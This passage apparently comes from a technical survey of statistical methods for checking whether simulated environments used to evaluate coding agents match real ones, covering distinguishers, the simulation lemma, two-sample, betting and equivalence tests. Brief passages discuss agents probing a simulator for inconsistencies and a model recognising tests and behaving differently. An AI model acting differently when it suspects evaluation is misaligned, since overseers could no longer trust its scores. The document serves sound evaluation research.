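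*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a guarantee for weaker detectors. If a model approximately minimises the next-token loss, no recurrent neural network of bounded size can distinguish the model's output from the training data over a window of k tokens. This is encouraging for simulators trained on recorded sessions, but the prefixes in this result come from the training distribution, and a new agent's commands may not. The agent may also be a more capable detector than the networks the result covers.

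### Agents that probe

The accumulation bound holds for every agent because it assumes that e applies to every prefix and action. In practice, evaluators measure errors on only some commands, and an agent can choose others. For example, it can list a directory, see a file whose name the simulator has just generated, and ask for the file's size and then its contents. If the size doesn't match the contents, the agent has found an inconsistency that no fixed list of commands could have targeted, since nobody knew the file's name beforehand.

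Cryptographers have the same difficulty when they compare a cipher with an ideal one, since an attacker can choose each input after seeing the earlier outputs. Maurer (2002), in *Indistinguishability of Random Systems*, defines a random system as a sequence of conditional distributions, one for each output given the inputs so far and the earlier outputs. An environment is a random system with commands as inputs and responses as outputs. The definition doesn't depend on how the environment works inside, so a language model and a Linux container with the same conditional distributions would be the same random system.

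In Maurer's framework, a distinguisher is itself a random system that chooses each input based on previous outputs and gives a verdict after k inputs. The maximal advantage over all distinguishers is the TV between trajectories under the k-step agent that maximizes it.

Computing a maximum over all adaptive strategies is usually infeasible, but Maurer proves a shortcut. If two systems behave identically until some event occurs, a distinguisher's advantage is at most the probability that it triggers the event. Suppose an evaluator runs the coding agent in a real container, where file commands work exactly as they do for users, and uses a language model to imitate only the network. The simulated and real environments are identical until the agent sends a network request. If a particular agent sends one in 4% of its runs, the TV between its simulated and real trajectories is at most 0.04, however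 poor the imitation is.

Maurer also gives a condition under which adaptive strategies are no better at triggering the event than a fixed list of inputs. Given the inputs so far, the chance of triggering it at the next step must not depend on the earlier outputs. Coding agents generally violate this condition. For example, an agent may need to read a server's address in a configuration file before it can contact the server. Jetchev, Özen and Stam (2012), in *Understanding Adaptivity*, report that later work misread the theorem and dropped one of its hypotheses, and they give a simple example in which the conclusion fails without it.

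Lanzenberger and Maurer (2020) show in *Coupling of Random Systems* that the maximal advantage can be interpreted without an agent. Any random system can make all its random choices in advance, which leaves a deterministic system with a fixed answer to every possible sequence of inputs. We can therefore draw a complete simulated environment and a complete real one together, before any agent acts. They prove that the maximal advantage equals the smallest probability, over all ways of drawing them together, that the two environments differ anywhere.

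A small case shows why this is surprising. Suppose an agent can issue one of two commands, and each fails with probability 0.1 in the real environment and 0.2 in the simulated one. The best advantage is 0.1. If we couple the environments' answers to each command independently of the other, the environments disagree on at least one command 19% of the time. But the agent issues only one command, so nobody can observe whether the two failures are related, and we may let both commands fail together within each environment. The environments then disagree only when the simulated commands fail and the real ones do not, which is 10% of the time. The proof for longer interactions repeats this construction by induction on the number of inputs.

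If the maximal advantage is 0.05, we can pair simulated environments with real ones so that 95% of the pairs would respond identically to anything an agent might do within the allowed number of steps. The real environments in the matching pairs are not a typical sample of real environments, so Lanzenberger and Maurer warn against concluding that the simulator "works perfectly 95% of the time". In their example, two independent bits are each at distance 0.1 from a fair coin, and their exclusive-or (which is 1 when the bits differ) is at distance 0.02. Treating 0.1 as each bit's failure rate and multiplying would give 0.01.

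A guarantee over all agents may also be more than an evaluator needs. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) discuss several standards for simulators in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. The strictest requires trajectories to match under every policy of interest. They consider this infeasible for large environments, and wasteful if the simulator has limited capacity. Their example is a room with a television showing static. A simulator that omits the static gets the trajectories wrong but can still predict every policy's score correctly. They prefer simulators that predict scores and focus on the situations that relevant policies reach.

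That is reasonable for a robot that ignores the television. It is riskier for a language model that may recognise tests, because the model could infer from the missing static that the room is not real. If the model behaves differently because of such a cue, its score also depends on the cue.

### From trajectories to scores

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from numerical rewards, use a result of this kind called the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to bound the error from computing a policy's value in an imperfect model. The standard setting is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The value is the expected weighted sum of rewards, which is at most 1/(1 − γ).

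If the model's rewards are correct and its transitions are within a TV of e in every state, the original lemma bounds the error in value by γe/(1 − γ)². Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this is often far too pessimistic. The usual proof assumes that the model misplaces a further fraction e of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all there is. They instead track the overlap between the two distributions of states, which after t steps is at least (1 − e)^t, and obtain the bound

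1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)).

With γ = 0.995, the largest possible value is 200. For e = 0.001, the original lemma bounds the error at about 40, and the new bound is about 33. For e = 0.01, the original lemma's bound is 398, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 200, while the new bound is 133.

No better bound exists under the same assumptions. Lobel and Parr show this with a two-state example in which the agent earns 1 per step in the first state and nothing in the second. The agent stays in the first state forever in the real environment, but in the model it moves to the second with probability e at each step and never returns. A simulated repository with a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming permanently corrupted at each command would have the same effect on a coding agent's score.

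A coding agent's environment rarely fits the Markov assumption, at least if the state is only what the transcript shows. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) prove a version for whole histories that doesn't need this assumption. They had OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol direct two human workers in Cairo by chat to build as many desk lamps as possible from parts on a fixed budget. They then used the records to build a simulation in which a language model plays the workers, the shops and the city. Their theorem bounds the difference between an agent's expected scores in the real and simulated settings by the maximum score times the sum of the average step errors.

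The average in this theorem is over the histories that this particular agent produces in the real environment, so an error counts only as often as the agent encounters it. A limit on this average is much easier to satisfy than a limit on the error at every possible prefix, but it gives a slightly looser bound. With an average error of 0.001 at each of 200 steps, the bound is 20% of the maximum score instead of 18%, because the errors might all fall in different runs.

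By symmetry, the average could also be over histories from the simulation. Neither version is easy to apply to a new agent. The first requires real histories of that agent, which the evaluator is trying to do without, and the second requires knowing how the real environment would have responded in the simulated histories, which nobody knows. Ahmed and Khalil do not estimate the step errors, and they state that their bound gives no numerical guarantee.

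Ahmed and Khalil divide the errors by cause, which shows which ones more data could fix. Some occur because the language model departs from the facts it was given. For example, real workers regularly made mistakes, but the model generated none on its own, so the researchers had a separate program insert them at random. More observations of Cairo would not have fixed this. Other errors come from small samples. Technicians missed a promised time in 3 of 5 real cases, and the researchers estimate that they would need about 65 cases to know the rate to within ten percentage points. The remaining errors concern things the workers never saw, such as the stock of a shop that nobody visited. The researchers had to draw these values from plausible ranges, and none of their checks measures how far off the values are.

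### Actions that the recordings do not contain

If the older agent that produced the reference data never force-pushed to a shared code repository (which overwrites the existing history), the recordings don't show whether the server would have blocked a force-push or carried it out. A simulator built from them may get this wrong, and comparing it with the same recordings cannot reveal the error. Even OpenAI's sensible check, which ran the old model in the simulation on its own recorded prefixes, has this limit, because a close match is evidence only about the commands that the old model issues.

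Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*. They study operators who use a simulator to choose actions in a real system, such as a retailer deciding how much stock to order. If a store sells out, the retailer learns that customers wanted at least that much, but not whether a larger order would also have sold.

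Their theorem states that two environments produce exactly the same distribution of histories if they start in the same way and respond identically wherever the operating policy goes, even if they differ at some state-action pair that the policy has no chance of reaching. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. If the histories have the same distribution up to some step, the policy chooses its next action in the same way in both environments. Both respond identically to every action it might choose, so the histories also have the same distribution one step later.

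Any rule that raises an alarm based on the histories is therefore equally likely to raise one in either environment. Its false alarm rate and miss rate add up to 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. Neither more data from the same policy nor a better detector helps.

In practice, a new agent will often do things the old one did only rarely. If the new agent reaches each situation at most C times as often as the old one, its average step error is at most C times the error measured on the old agent's data. But C can become large over a long run. Suppose the new agent is at most 1.01 times as likely as the old one to take any given action in any situation. After 200 steps, it may still be about seven times as likely to produce a particular trajectory, because 1.01^200 is about 7.3. If the new agent takes an action the old one never took, no finite C exists.

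Even without access to the target, an evaluator can run the new agent in the simulation and measure the share of runs that contain at least one step outside the reference data. By the coupling argument, the TV between simulated and real trajectories is at most this share plus the accumulated error on the steps the data cover. If 30% of simulated runs contain an uncovered step and the covered steps contribute at most 0.05, the TV is at most 0.35.

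Deciding which steps count as covered takes judgement. After forty commands almost every prefix is unique, so the recordings cover hardly anything if only exact matches count. The evaluator has to treat some prefixes as equivalent, for instance if the same files exist and the same command comes next, and this assumes that the remaining differences do not affect the response. Ahmed and Khalil used a rough measure of this kind. Of the entries in their simulation logs that named a business, 67% to 75% named only businesses that the real workers or the original agent had dealt with. They note that this overstates coverage, partly because they had to invent some of the facts about those businesses too.

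The direct remedy is to try the missing actions in the target. Parikh and colleagues show that this has an unavoidable drawback in their setting. A detector's advantage is at most the probability that the operator tries at least one of the actions whose effects may have changed, and if nothing has changed, every such attempt leaves the operator worse off. For a coding agent, someone would have to force-push to a real repository to see what happens. An engineer can do that on a repository nobody needs, but not every dangerous action has a harmless version that the server treats the same way.

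Knowledge of how the environment works can replace some of these experiments. Parikh and colleagues give conditions under which the responses to familiar actions determine the responses to untried ones, because both depend on the same hidden quantity in a known way. With software, this knowledge can be more complete. If the simulation runs the same server code with the same configuration as the target, it will handle a force-push as the target does, even if no agent has ever attempted one. The evaluator then has to establish that the code and configuration are the same, which recordings of an agent that never force-pushed cannot confirm.

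## Tests that detect a difference

A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that the simulated and real data come from the same distribution, and rejects it if the samples differ by more than chance would explain. The programmer who judged 20 pairs of tool responses ran a small test of this kind. Software can do the same with thousands of responses, either by training a classifier to tell simulated responses from real ones or by measuring how similar the responses are to one another.

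### The classifier test

In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) analyse a test that can use any classifier. The version below shuffles the labels to get the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

1. Collect equal numbers of simulated and real items, and label each with its origin.
2. Split the items at random into a training set and a held-out set.
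3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels.
4. Apply the classifier to the held-out set and record its accuracy.
5. Shuffle the held-out labels 999 times, leaving the classifier's predictions as they are, and compute the accuracy each time.
6. Count the shuffles whose accuracy is at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value. Reject the null hypothesis if it is at most 0.05, or whatever false alarm rate you chose beforehand.

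If the null hypothesis is true, the labels are unrelated to the items, so the real labelling is one of 1,000 equally likely ones. The chance that its accuracy ranks in the top 5% is therefore at most 5%. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that this guarantee holds at any sample size, provided the items are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution.

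Lopez-Paz and Oquab skip the shuffling and compare the number of correct answers with what a guesser would get. This also gives them an approximate formula for the test's power, which produces these values at a false alarm rate of 5%:

| Held-out items | True accuracy 51% | True accuracy 55% | True accuracy 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9% | 41% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 94% | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 64% | over 99% | over 99% |

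More training data usually makes the classifier more accurate but leaves fewer items for the test. A simple classifier needs little training but misses complicated patterns, so the best split between training and test data depends on the kind of difference, which the evaluator doesn't know.

Most classifiers output a probability, and evaluators usually label an item "simulated" when it exceeds 0.5. That cutoff can miss a rare difference. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, compared a 12-dimensional normal distribution with a copy in which 1% of the points came from a shifted distribution, testing 10,000 points of each kind. The p-value was 0.65 with a cutoff of 0.5 and 0.0009 with a cutoff of 0.7, at which the classifier flagged 75 points from the altered distribution and 13 from the original. The same problem arises when a simulator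 gets one response in a hundred wrong. An evaluator may search for the best cutoff on the held-out data, but only if they repeat the search in every shuffle.

Unequal sample sizes also call for a different cutoff, because maximising accuracy favours the more common label. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) therefore moves the cutoff to minimise the average of the two labels' error rates.

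Matched environments cause a less obvious problem, because every simulated item has a near-twin in the real data. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, trained a neural network to distinguish two bit-identical sets of simulator data and got a held-out AUC of 0.29, far below the chance level of 0.5. The network had memorised its training items, so it gave their held-out twins the same labels, which were always wrong because the twins came from the other set. A two-sided test would have counted this AUC as overwhelming evidence that the identical sets differed. They fixed the problem by stopping training when performance on separate validation data stopped improving, which brought the AUC to 0.506. It is also sensible to keep both twins on the same side of the train-test split and to shuffle labels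 by swapping them within pairs.

### A lower bound on the distance

With enough data, a test will reject the null hypothesis for any imperfect simulator, so the size of the difference is more useful than the p-value. A detector's true advantage is at most the total variation distance (TV), but its advantage on held-out data can be higher by chance, so Michel and Näf subtract a margin for sampling error.

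Suppose the classifier flags a share *a* of *m* simulated items and a share *b* of *n* real ones. If the evaluator fixed the cutoff beforehand and the samples are large, then with about 95% confidence TV is at least

a − b − 1.645 × √(a(1 − a)/m + b(1 − b)/n).

For example, if a classifier flags 300 of 500 simulated responses and 225 of 500 real ones, its observed advantage is 0.15 and the margin is 0.051, so the evaluator can conclude that TV is at least 0.099. If the formula gives a negative number, the bound is zero, which is uninformative because TV is never negative.

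Choosing the cutoff on the same held-out data would make this bound too high, because the cutoff that looks best does so partly by chance. Michel and Näf's second method accounts for this choice. It sorts the held-out items by score and counts, at each position in the ranking, how many items up to that point are of one kind. It then reports the smallest TV that could plausibly produce counts this uneven at every position at once.

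In Michel and Näf's example with 1% altered points, this method gives a lower bound of 0.0022, whereas the fixed cutoff of 0.5 gives zero. The true TV, which they describe as difficult to determine, can be calculated from their set-up. Mixing 1% of a second distribution into a first produces a TV equal to 1% of the TV distance between the two, or 0.0097 here. If they had fixed the cutoff at 0.7 in advance, the simpler formula would have given 0.0047. An evaluator can get most of that improvement by choosing the cutoff on a separate validation set.

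Even with unlimited held-out data, the bound can reach only the classifier's true advantage. Reducing a response to a single score discards information, so the TV between the scores is never larger than the TV between the responses. Tao and colleagues show that, with equal numbers of simulated and real items, the bound falls short of TV by exactly twice the gap between the classifier's error rate and the lowest possible error rate. For example, if TV is 0.30, the best detector errs 35% of the time, and a classifier that errs 42% of the time gives a bound of only 0.16.

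Tao and colleagues also derive how quickly the shortfall shrinks as training data accumulate. They assume that the data are normally distributed and that the classifier has the right mathematical form for them. Under those assumptions, estimation is easiest when the distributions are far apart, but a good simulator's distribution is close to its target's. Nobody knows the right form for raw tool responses, either.

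### The kernel test

The test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no training, only a kernel to measure how similar two items are. If the simulated and real responses come from the same distribution, two responses from the same source should be no more alike on average than two from different sources. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, estimate

MMD² = (average similarity of two simulated items) + (average similarity of two real items) − 2 × (average similarity of a simulated and a real item).

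To run the test:

1. Choose a kernel without looking at the labels.
2. Pool the two samples and compute the similarity of every pair of items.
3. Compute MMD² from this table, leaving out each item's similarity to itself.
4. Shuffle the labels 999 times and recompute MMD² each time from the same table.
5. Calculate the p-value as in the classifier test.

The simplest kernel gives a similarity of 1 if two responses fall into the same category and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, simulated test runs pass, fail or time out with probabilities 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, and real runs do so with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Two simulated runs fall into the same category with probability 0.6728, two real runs with probability 0.54, and a simulated and a real run with probability 0.598. MMD² is therefore 0.6728 + 0.54 − 2 × 0.598 = 0.0168, which equals the sum of the squared differences in probability,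 0.10² + 0.02² + 0.08². *AgentProv* (2026) applies this kernel to the tools that an agent picks in response to standard prompts, to check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises.

Setting the threshold by shuffling makes the test much more sensitive than using a threshold that has to be valid for every distribution. Gretton and colleagues derive a threshold of the latter kind, which is an MMD of about 0.22 for 500 real and 500 simulated responses. The MMD in the example is 0.13, so a test with that threshold would usually miss the difference. A permutation test would detect it easily, because the sample would contain about 50 real timeouts and 10 simulated ones.

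The choice of kernel largely determines which differences a test can detect in free text. A kernel that counts only exact matches can in principle detect any difference, but long responses rarely repeat, so it detects nothing with realistic samples. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead counted the positions at which two texts have the same token, to test whether companies that sell access to language models had altered them. In trials on 25 prompts with an average of 10 samples each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with reduced numerical precision or a hidden watermark. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models as different from Meta's released weights.

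*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) had much less success with the same method. Against reduced-precision versions of smaller models, the test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the power of a test that ignores the data. The position-by-position kernel is also weak for tool responses, because one extra token at the beginning shifts everything after it and makes two otherwise identical outputs look unrelated.

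The meaning of an MMD value depends on its kernel. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that values from different kernels are not comparable, and compares kernels by the power of their permutation tests. A classifier's advantage is easier to interpret because it is a lower bound on TV for any classifier.

Neither MMD nor a neural classifier is reliably more powerful. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared research papers from different subfields, and their neural classifier detected the difference every time, while the standard MMD test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the subfields. But the differences between those subfields are large. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael planted 15 faults in physics simulators, and when they logged the faulty and correct versions independently, MMD and a neural classifier each found 12 of them.

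Both methods also help locate a difference. An evaluator can read the responses that the classifier labelled correctly with the most confidence, or those whose average similarity to simulated responses most exceeds their average similarity to real ones.

### Steps and whole trajectories

In a per-step test, an item is a response together with its prefix and command. The simulated and real responses should follow the same prefixes, since otherwise the classifier can tell simulated items from real ones by their prefixes alone. Gao and colleagues built this requirement into their kernel by setting the similarity between texts that answer different prompts to zero. Their MMD is then an average of one comparison per prompt.

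This requires several responses from each side to every prefix, but a recorded session contains only one real response to each. An evaluator can work around this by having the simulator generate, say, 19 responses to each recorded prefix and measuring how similar the real one is to them on average. Each shuffle repeats the measurement with one of the 20 responses, picked at random, in place of the real one. If the real responses are unusually similar or dissimilar to the others, the simulator's distribution is wrong.

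When a tool is deterministic, a single mismatch between its output and the simulator's proves a difference. *EnvSimBench* (2026) applies this test to 191 tool environments, running actions in an ordinary program and comparing the results with a language model's predictions. It starts each prediction from the recorded state, so earlier errors do not carry over. It also checks the tool's reply and the updated state separately, because a simulator can output a reply confirming that a file was deleted but leave the file in the updated state.

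In a trajectory-level test, each item is a complete run, and the same agent has to produce both samples. The evaluator must convert each run into a form that a kernel or classifier can handle. In *SIMEVAL-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026), a toolkit for checking simulated users of search engines, the default is a list of 156 numbers that records how often each type of event occurs and how often one type follows another. This list would reveal a simulated user who never reformulates a query. A similar summary of a coding agent's runs would miss a simulator that forgets what the agent wrote to a file, because the sequence of event types may still be normal.

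### Dependence within a trajectory

A hundred trajectories of 200 steps each contain 20,000 steps, but these are not independent observations, because steps from the same session share a repository, a programmer and a task. If a held-out real session resembles the simulated ones in the training set, the classifier will mislabel many of its steps together.

Even a weak correlation matters in long trajectories. Suppose each trajectory has 200 steps, and the correlation between the classifier's being right on any two of them is 0.05. The variance of its average accuracy is then 1 + 199 × 0.05, or about 11, times what it would be for independent steps. A test calibrated to a 5% false alarm rate as if the steps were independent will have an actual rate of about 31%.

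Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael measured the effect by comparing a simulator with itself, changing only the random seed, so every alarm was false. The simulator was Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, and their test looked for violations of physical constraints such as conservation of energy. They cut each of eight trajectories into four blocks and treated the 32 blocks as independent. At a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, the test raised false alarms in 10.2% of 500 comparisons on noiseless data, and in 2.6% when they added measurement noise. The 10.2% figure comes from a version without the usual minimum size for a violation to count. With that minimum, noiseless data produced no false alarms.

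Shuffling whole trajectories instead of blocks gave a false alarm rate of at most 1.4%, which is consistent with the nominal 1% given the number of comparisons. The block method also kept to the nominal rate on Reacher, a robot arm for which each pose was sampled independently. This is good evidence that dependence caused the excess false alarms.

On noisy data, shuffling whole trajectories detected faults about as well as shuffling blocks, finding 12 of the 15 planted faults compared with 11. But the test needs enough trajectories to produce a small p-value. Three from each side can be relabelled in only 20 ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.05. With eight from each side there are 12,870 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00008.

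All steps from one session belong on the same side of the training split. For a lower bound on TV, the evaluator can use one randomly chosen step from each session, or compute the margin from the variation between sessions. If several sessions come from the same repository, it may be safer to treat the repository, rather than the session, as the unit.

Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems*, instead keep only observations that are enough time steps apart to be nearly independent. To find this gap, they take two points from each of many independent trajectories, using the same gap in every trajectory, and test whether the later point depends on the earlier one. They widen the gap until the test no longer detects dependence, then run the ordinary MMD test on the thinned data.

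They tried this on motion data from 35 people walking with and without a knee brace. Most of the dependence was gone after about five footsteps. They kept one point every 4 seconds, which cut each trajectory from roughly 14,000 points to 25. A gap of 6 seconds would have fitted their theory better but left too little data. Labelling each trajectory by its nearest neighbour in MMD identified the brace with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for the better of two standard classifiers.

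The method assumes that the system is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time. Walking on a treadmill is nearly stationary, but a coding session is not, because agents typically read files at the beginning and run tests towards the end. The dependence between steps also may not fade, since a file deleted at step 3 is still missing at step 200. Comparing whole trajectories is safer for such data.

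### Differences the agent cannot see

A test can also reject the null hypothesis because of a difference that doesn't affect the agent. Real logs might store times in whole seconds and simulated ones in milliseconds, or the simulator's logs might lack a field that production systems fill in. A classifier will use any such clue, and its high accuracy then results from differences in how the logs were recorded.

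SIMEVAL-IR therefore reports a classifier's AUC together with four others:

- A metadata-only classifier sees which fields are present but not their contents.
- A structural-only classifier sees only statistics about the sequence of actions.
- A masked-feature classifier does without anything related to session length.
- A permutation baseline uses randomly shuffled labels, so its AUC should be near 0.5.

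If the metadata-only AUC reaches 0.55, the classifier can recognise the data format without looking at behaviour. If the permutation AUC reaches 0.55, the procedure itself is flawed, for example because the same session appears in both training and test data. In either case, the toolkit drops the realism score from its report.

Zerhoudi ran these audits on four simulators of how people click on search results, using two collections of real sessions. The main scores ranged from 0.577 to 0.804 on one collection and from 0.822 to 0.919 on the other. These scores probably reflect behaviour, because the metadata-only AUC never exceeded 0.50 and the permutation AUC never exceeded 0.55.

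The 0.55 limit is a rule of thumb that doesn't account for sample size. The smaller collection has 1,257 sessions. With that many of each kind, chance typically moves an AUC by only about 0.01, so a metadata-only score of 0.54 would be strong evidence of a leak. A clean result also doesn't rule out clues in the contents of the fields, such as how timestamps are rounded.

In an agent evaluation, the test should receive exactly what the agent sees, and everything else should be removed. A timestamp in the evaluator's own log is irrelevant, but one that appears when the agent lists a directory is part of the environment. If the simulated files all have the same modification time, the agent may notice, and deleting the timestamps before the test would hide this fault.

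Some differences come from the agent rather than the environment. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that the MMD between copies of the same model can be large when they run on different software. If the agent runs on different software in the simulation than it did in the target recordings, the test may reject even a perfect simulation.

### Many features and repeated looks

Evaluators often compare simple features one at a time, such as response length, exit codes or the frequency of error messages. A rejection then identifies the feature that differs. But with 40 independent features and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%.

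The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of tests, so each of the 40 features would need a p-value of at most 0.00125. This keeps the overall rate at or below 5% even if the features are related. It also requires enough shuffles, since 499 can't produce a p-value below 0.002. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael used 10,000 for this reason. When features are strongly related, Bonferroni is stricter than necessary, and the evaluator can instead use the largest standardised difference over all features as a single statistic. The evaluator recomputes that maximum in every shuffle, giving all features of a trajectory the same shuffled label.

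Good features can matter more than the choice of test. When Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael ran the MMD test on violations of each physical constraint instead of raw positions and speeds, it found 14 of the 15 faults, up from 6. The neural classifier improved only from 8 to 9. A coding agent's environment has similar constraints. For example, a file's reported size must match its contents.

Checking the data repeatedly also produces false alarms. If an evaluator computes a p-value after every batch of sessions and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, each check is another chance to get a low p-value by luck. With ten equally spaced checks on a simple average, the false alarm rate is about 19%.

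Testing by betting avoids this problem. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) describes a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose the programmer again compares pairs of tool responses. Before each pair, the evaluator bets a fifth of the current wealth that the programmer will pick the simulated one. The wealth is multiplied by 1.2 if she is right and by 0.8 if she is wrong. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis if the wealth ever reaches 20.

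If the null hypothesis is true, every bet is fair, so the expected wealth is 1 whenever the evaluator stops. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because otherwise an evaluator who stopped at that point would expect to hold more than 1. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) credits this inequality to Jean Ville. If the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis only when the wealth reaches 20, the false alarm rate is at most 5%, no matter how often they look or why they stop.

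After 12 correct answers out of 20, the wealth would be about 1.5. That is hardly any evidence, but the evaluator may continue with more pairs, which the fixed test does not allow. This flexibility makes the test less sensitive than the fixed test at any given sample size. With 15 correct out of 20, the fixed test rejects, while the wealth is only about 5. If the programmer's true rate is 60%, the wealth typically takes around 150 pairs to reach 20.

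The stake can depend on everything that has happened so far, so a classifier can take the programmer's place and retrain after each pair, without setting data aside for training. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) develops tests of this kind that adapt the sample size to the unknown difference, and extends them to distributions that change over time. These tests suit recorded sessions. If the simulator is perfect, the real and simulated responses to a given prefix are interchangeable regardless of the earlier steps, so each bet is fair even when all the pairs come from one session. However, the bettor must not see later prefixes, because they contain the real response.

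Betting can also test many features at once. The evaluator can divide the initial wealth equally among 40 bettors, one for each feature, and reject if their combined wealth reaches 20. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) describes a more general class of tests called e-processes, which need only have an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time. It shows that when the null hypothesis specifies a single distribution, a betting strategy can do at least as well as any e-process. These tests can still miss a difference that none of the bets target, so wealth that stays near 1 does not prove that the environments match.

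## Why passing a test does not prove closeness

A two-sample test can provide evidence that a simulator differs from its target, but passing the test is not evidence that the two are close. To show closeness, an evaluator needs an upper bound on the distance between them. For total variation distance (TV), the evaluator often cannot get a useful upper bound without making assumptions about the data or settling for a weaker claim.

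### Two opposite errors

Suppose a classifier can tell simulated tool responses from real ones with a true accuracy of 55%, so TV is at least 0.10. With 200 held-out responses, the classifier test detects this only 41% of the time. The simulator passes the other 59% of the time, even though some behaviour could be ten percentage points more common in real use than in the simulation.

A much better simulator, with a TV of 0.01, changes the probability of any behaviour by at most one percentage point. The best detector is right 50.5% of the time. With a million held-out responses, chance typically moves the accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, so this detector scores about ten standard deviations above guessing and the simulator practically always fails the test.

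An evaluator who wants a pass can therefore get one by collecting little data. Liu and Gandy (2026) give both errors in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* as reasons not to use ordinary tests to show that two distributions are practically the same.

One partial remedy, from particle physics, is a tolerant test. Its null hypothesis is that the distance between simulator and target is at most some tolerance, so it rejects only if the data show a larger distance. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) studies such tests for physicists who compare collider data with simulations of the Standard Model. They know these simulations are slightly inaccurate and don't want to mistake a simulator's flaw for a new particle. A tolerant test keeps a good simulator from failing over a trivial difference, but a bad one can still pass if the sample is small.

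### Reversing the null hypothesis

An equivalence test has the opposite null hypothesis, that the distance is at least the tolerance, so rejecting it is evidence that the simulator is close to its target. The test's false alarm rate is the probability of certifying a simulator that is too far away, and a simulator tested with too little data fails. Pharmacologists adopted such tests to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an established one.

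The simplest version compares two averages. *Multiple testing* (2026) gives the example of checking that a new variety of potato contains about as much of some molecule as an existing one. The method, called two one-sided tests, also works for the rate at which commands time out:

1. Choose a tolerance, say three percentage points.
2. Test the hypothesis that the simulated rate is at least three points below the real rate.
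3. Test the hypothesis that it is at least three points above.
4. Declare the rates equivalent if both tests reject.

Suppose two rates count as equivalent if they differ by less than three percentage points, and 30 of 1,000 simulated commands and 40 of 1,000 real ones time out. The observed difference is −1 point, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points for each one-sided test at the 5% level. The two tests therefore reject a difference of three points or more in either direction, and the rates are equivalent by this standard. With 3 timeouts in 100 and 4 in 100, the margin of error is 4.3 points and neither test rejects, so the data do not establish equivalence. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case.

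Each of the two tests can use the full 5% error rate because their null hypotheses can't both be true. To falsely declare closeness, the evaluator has to reject the true one.

If an evaluator certifies equivalence only when a 95% upper confidence bound on the distance between the simulator and its target is below the tolerance, a simulator whose true distance exceeds the tolerance will pass at most 5% of the time.

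The tolerance should come from the decision that the evaluation supports. If a company can accept unauthorised deletions in 5% of real sessions and expects to show a rate of at most 2% in simulation, the tolerance for total variation distance is 0.03. If the bound on the simulated rate and the certified bound on the distance each hold with 97.5% confidence, the conclusion about real sessions holds with at least 95% confidence.

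Liu and Gandy observe that in clinical trials, regulations sometimes determine the tolerance. They also propose calculating it from the sample, as the smallest tolerance at which the test would have a chosen power, such as 80%, if the two distributions were identical. A smaller sample then leads to a larger tolerance. This calculation is useful for showing what a given amount of data could certify. If the calculated tolerance is larger than the decision allows, the evaluator should collect more data rather than accept the larger tolerance.

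### The impossibility theorem

*Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) proves that for continuous data, such as exact response times, any upper bound on TV that is valid for all pairs of distributions is useless. If the bound is valid with 95% confidence, it equals 1, the largest possible TV, in at least 95% of repetitions. This is true for any sample size, even if each response is a single measurement and the simulator is perfect. An evaluator could do just as well by ignoring the data and reporting 1 with probability 95% and 0 otherwise.

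For the proof, suppose an evaluator has 1,000 responses from a perfect simulator and 1,000 from the target. Suppose also that a second simulator stores a billion responses from the first and answers each query by picking one of them at random.

The total variation (TV) distance between the second simulator and the target is 1, because a detector with a copy of the simulator's list can label a response "simulated" if it is on the list. A fresh real response comes from a continuous distribution, so it has zero probability of matching an entry exactly. When the evaluator checks the second simulator, a valid 95% upper bound on TV must therefore equal 1 in at least 95% of repetitions.

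But the evaluator can rarely tell which simulator produced the sample. The samples differ only if the second simulator picks the same entry twice. In 1,000 draws, the probability of this is at most 1,000 × 999 / (2 × 1,000,000,000), or about 0.0005. So the bound must also equal 1 for the perfect simulator in at least 94.95% of repetitions. A longer list brings this figure as close to 95% as we like.

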